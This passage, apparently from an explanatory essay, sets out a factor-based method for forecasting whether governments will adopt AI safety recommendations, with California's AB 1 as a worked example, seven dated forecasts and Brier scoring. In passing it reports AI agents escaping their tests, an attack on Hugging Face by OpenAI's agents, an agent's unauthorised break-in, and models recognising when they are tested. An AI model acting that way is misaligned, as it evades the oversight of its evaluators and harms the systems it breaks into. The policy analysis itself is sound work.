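| Did the funder want it? | The people who decide have publicly asked for it (up to ×2) | They have spoken against it (down to ×0.5) |
| Is a decision pending? | A bill or budget should settle it before the deadline (up to ×2) | Nothing is scheduled (down to ×0.5) |
| What does it cost? | It fits an existing budget (up to ×1.25) | It needs a large new sum (down to ×0.5) |
| Who bears the cost? | The people affected mostly gain (up to ×1.5) | An organised group would have to accept a duty it resists (down to ×0.5) |
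| Does an office exist? | It has staff and powers already (up to ×2) | Someone would have to create it (down to ×0.5) |
| How specific is it? | It comes with draft text or a named sum (up to ×1.25) | It is a finding with no proposed action (down to ×0.75) |

These factors are judgements informed by the historical cases and the experiments. Nobody has estimated them from data, and another careful reader of the same cases could choose different factors.

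Only the factor for an existing office is supported by data. In the American city trials, the odds of adoption were 2 for changes to messages that the city already sent and 0.13 for new messages, compared with 0.38 overall. Dividing by the overall odds gives factors of about 5 and 0.35. Both are too extreme for national AI policy, where even an existing office usually needs new money or powers, so the table uses 2 and 0.5.

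Cost can raise the odds of action only slightly because, in the government reviews, it affected how much funders paid more than which advice they took. Specificity can move the odds only within a narrow range because draft text helps, but a precise request is also easier to fall short of.

A forecaster should count each fact only once. Suppose a minister is enthusiastic, has scheduled a decision and has told an office to prepare. Doubling the odds of action for each of these signs would raise a forecast from 30 per cent to 77 per cent. But the scheduling and the preparation may both result from the enthusiasm. If so, it is fairer to double the odds once, which gives 46 per cent.

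### A worked example

On 18 November 2026 the California government released new recommendations on AI safety after consulting four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include independent safety testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and use. The funder here is the legislature and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who takes over in January. The deadline is 31 October 2027, about a month later in the year than Newsom's signing of SB 53.

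Action means a signed law that requires the largest developers to let people they do not employ assess their models before release. The duty may start after October 2027. The company may pay for the assessment, because the recommendations left the legislature to decide who pays and who chooses, as Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out in a comment reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). A law that only makes companies disclose whether they use outsiders, as SB 53 does, would not count.

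| Step | Reason | Factor | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Comparable advice to governments | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Wanted? | Becerra has promised such a law | ×2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Pending? | A bill is before the legislature | ×2 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Cost? | Moderate for the state | ×1 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Who bears it? | AI companies, which have resisted before | ×0.5 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Office? | Partly in place | ×1.5 | 1.29 | 56% |
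| Specific? | Yes, but the bill has already counted | ×1 | 1.29 | 56% |

Becerra said in November that he would move quickly to put "independent verification" and other safeguards into law, and that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, AB 1, on 7 December as the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

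The factor of 0.5 reflects the cuts to SB 53, which followed lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The office gets a factor of 1.5 because Newsom signed two relevant laws in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that can verify AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither is yet an established inspectorate, so the full factor of 2 would be too generous.

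The forecast is about 55 per cent, but it is sensitive to the choices behind it. Using factors of 1.5 instead of 2 for the first two questions would give 42 per cent, and factors of 3 would give 74. Starting from 20 per cent instead of 30 would give 43, and starting from 50 would give 75. The method is therefore too imprecise to distinguish a 50 per cent chance from a 60 per cent one, though it can distinguish either from 15 per cent.

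### Two known outcomes

SB 53 provides examples of an adopted recommendation and a dropped one from the same report. A forecaster working on 17 June 2025, when the experts published their report, would have given both a factor of 2 for a pending decision, because the Senate had already passed the bill.

For incident reporting, the forecaster might have applied a factor of 0.75 because companies would bear a fairly light duty, and 1.5 because California had an emergency office. The odds are 0.43 × 2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.96, or 49 per cent. The legal safe harbour for outside researchers would have taken away companies' power to ban unwelcome testing, which suggests a factor of 0.5. It needed no new office, so that factor stays at 1. The odds are 0.43 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.43, or 30 per cent again.

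The method ranks the two correctly but does not give a confident forecast for either. No legislator had publicly proposed a safe harbour, so the forecaster could have set the "wanted" factor at 0.5. This would have lowered the probability to 18 per cent and improved the method's record, but the argument for this change is appealing mainly because we now know the safe harbour failed.

Fitting known cases proves little. The factors came from cases whose outcomes were known, including SB 53, so they are almost guaranteed to agree with those cases. Six adjustable numbers can also fit two outcomes in countless ways, and coin tosses would predict both correctly one time in four. A better test would apply the factors unchanged to old assessments that played no part in choosing them, with a forecaster who does not know the outcomes. The best test is to forecast decisions before they are made.

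### Seven forecasts from December 2026

These forecasts date from 7 December 2026. Each starts from 30 per cent. The factors follow the order of the six questions, and the probabilities are rounded to the nearest five points.

| Conclusion | Funder and deadline | What would count | Factors | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for cyberattack ability before release | US Congress and president, 31 December 2027 | A federal law requires it | 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 | 15% |
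| Require outside audits | California, 31 October 2027 | A state law requires outside assessment before release | 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 | 55% |
| Widen incident reporting | California, 31 October 2027 | A state law makes an AI agent's unauthorised break-in reportable even if nobody is hurt | 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 × 1.5 × 1 | 65% |
| Pay for alignment research | British government, 31 December 2027 | Ministers announce at least £15 million of new public money for it | 1.5 × 1 × 0.75 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1 | 50% |
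| Commit long-term money to public computing for researchers | British government, 31 December 2027 | Ministers publish a sum for a year after 2030 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1 | 20% |
| Models increasingly recognise tests | British government, 31 December 2027 | Ministers or the AI Security Institute announce new money, staff or a rule for dealing with it | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 × 0.75 | 35% |
| AI may disrupt jobs | US Congress and president, 31 December 2027 | A federal law pays for help for workers displaced by AI, or makes employers report such losses | 1 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.75 | 10% |

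Congress has three serious AI bills to choose from. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, but any bill would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

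The factor for whether the funder wants it is 0.5 because Trump called in September to leave AI "exactly where it is". He could still change his mind, since his administration already decides in practice when some models come out. A short clause in the annual defence act might also be easier to pass than a whole bill. The federal testing centre scores 1.5 rather than 2 because PBS News reported doubts about its independence. The forecast depends on whether the law is enacted, not whether it is in force, since most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage. Voluntary testing, however thorough, would resolve the forecast as no.

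AB 1 would cut SB 53's usual limit for reporting incidents from 15 days to 24 hours, and to one hour if lives are in imminent danger. It would also cover incidents like those in the summer of 2026, when agents escaped their tests. Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi (2026) also wants California to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Scott Singer was the study's lead writer.

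This forecast is higher than the one for audits, although both depend largely on AB 1. If legislators have to compromise, they are more likely to give up the evaluators, as they gave up the audits in 2025. Federal law is less likely to interfere than it was in the summer. The first FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

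**Alignment research.** The AI Security Institute already runs a grant fund, and more funding would benefit researchers without imposing a new duty on anyone. In 2024 ministers committed to a Spending Review every two years, so the next is due in 2027. The forecast includes no extra factor for the review because the Treasury could settle the institute's whole budget without naming a sum for alignment. Contributions from companies do not count towards the £15 million, which matters because OpenAI and Microsoft helped pay for the last increase.

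Clifford asked for a ten-year commitment to public computing, but ministers have committed money only up to 2030. They probably won't extend that unless the Spending Review covers an unusually long period. The forecast question requires a commitment shorter than ten years, so even if the answer is yes, the recommendation could still be coded only as "acted on in part".

**Recognising tests.** Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute had published technical guidance on gaps in evaluating frontier models. Guidance shows interest but does not commit the institute to anything. This forecast would most likely fail harmlessly, with the institute continuing to study the problem using money it already has and never announcing a separate team or grant. Someone who counts such work as a useful response should put the probability much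 higher than 35 per cent.

**Jobs.** The 2026 International AI Safety Report discussed effects on the labour market but, as a synthesis, proposed no response. The three pending bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deal with dangerous models, not employment. The Labor Department could run a programme for displaced workers, and a Democratic Congress might want one, but the programme would need the president's signature and new money. Hearings, commissions and studies would not count as action. Most of the 10 per cent comes from the possibility that layoffs rise sharply in 2027 and voters force the subject up the agenda.

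### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 55 per cent forecast scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.20 if California passes the audit law and (0.55 − 0)² = 0.30 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The penalty grows quickly with misplaced confidence. The 15 per cent forecast on cyber testing would score 0.02 if Congress does nothing and 0.72 if it passes the law.

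Before each forecast is scored, someone other than the forecaster should resolve it as yes or no using the definition in the table, and should publish the document that settled it.

A score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a forecaster who ignores all six questions and says 30 per cent each time. If the seven probabilities are exactly right, they should score about 0.19 on average and the baseline about 0.23. But with so few forecasts, the baseline would still score better by luck about three times in ten, even if the outcomes were independent. The two California forecasts are not independent, so they provide less evidence than forecasts on two separate bills would. Showing that the six adjustments improve on the base rate would take dozens of resolved forecasts on different funders.

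### How the method goes wrong

Famous reports are a biased sample. Lighthill's report, for example, is much better remembered than the computing panel that disagreed with him. A forecaster who learns from famous cases will therefore overestimate how much assessments change funders' decisions, and may mistake a feature of famous reports for a cause of action. A forecaster can reduce this bias by choosing a funder and a year, listing every assessment the funder received that year, and coding all of them, including those nobody has mentioned since.

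Coding a case in hindsight distorts how the factors are scored as well as the outcome. Once a law has passed or failed, it is easy to find evidence that makes the result look inevitable, such as a speech showing that the governor always wanted the law or a lobbyist who was bound to defeat it. Coders working on past cases should use only documents dated before the decision and should score all six factors before reading about what followed. Vague replies such as "Agree" are especially risky, because a coder who knows that money came later will read them as promises.

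Funders may also act after a report without acting because of it. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom wrote that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" of his 2025 expert group. This is partly true, but some of the law's provisions were older than the group, and a governor has good reason to present a law as the product of expert advice. If AB 1 passes, it will be just as hard to tell whether expert advice led to it, because Newsom's office linked the November recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests, and Bauer-Kahan was writing bills about AI auditors before either group of experts had reported.

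The forecasts above concern only whether the funder acts. Estimating a report's influence also requires forecasting what the funder would have done without it. If someone thinks California would have had a 50 per cent chance of requiring outside assessment without the November recommendations, then the recommendations added about five points, even though the law may follow them closely. Nobody can score that second forecast, because nobody can observe what the funder would have done without the report.

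A coder who follows only the body that commissioned a report can make the opposite error, recording a recommendation as a failure when another government adopts it. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a recommendation that California drops may reappear in another state.

Assessment writers could also use the method in harmful ways. An author who wants a record of having recommendations adopted can use the six questions to identify those a funder was going to adopt anyway, and leave out others the funder needs to hear.
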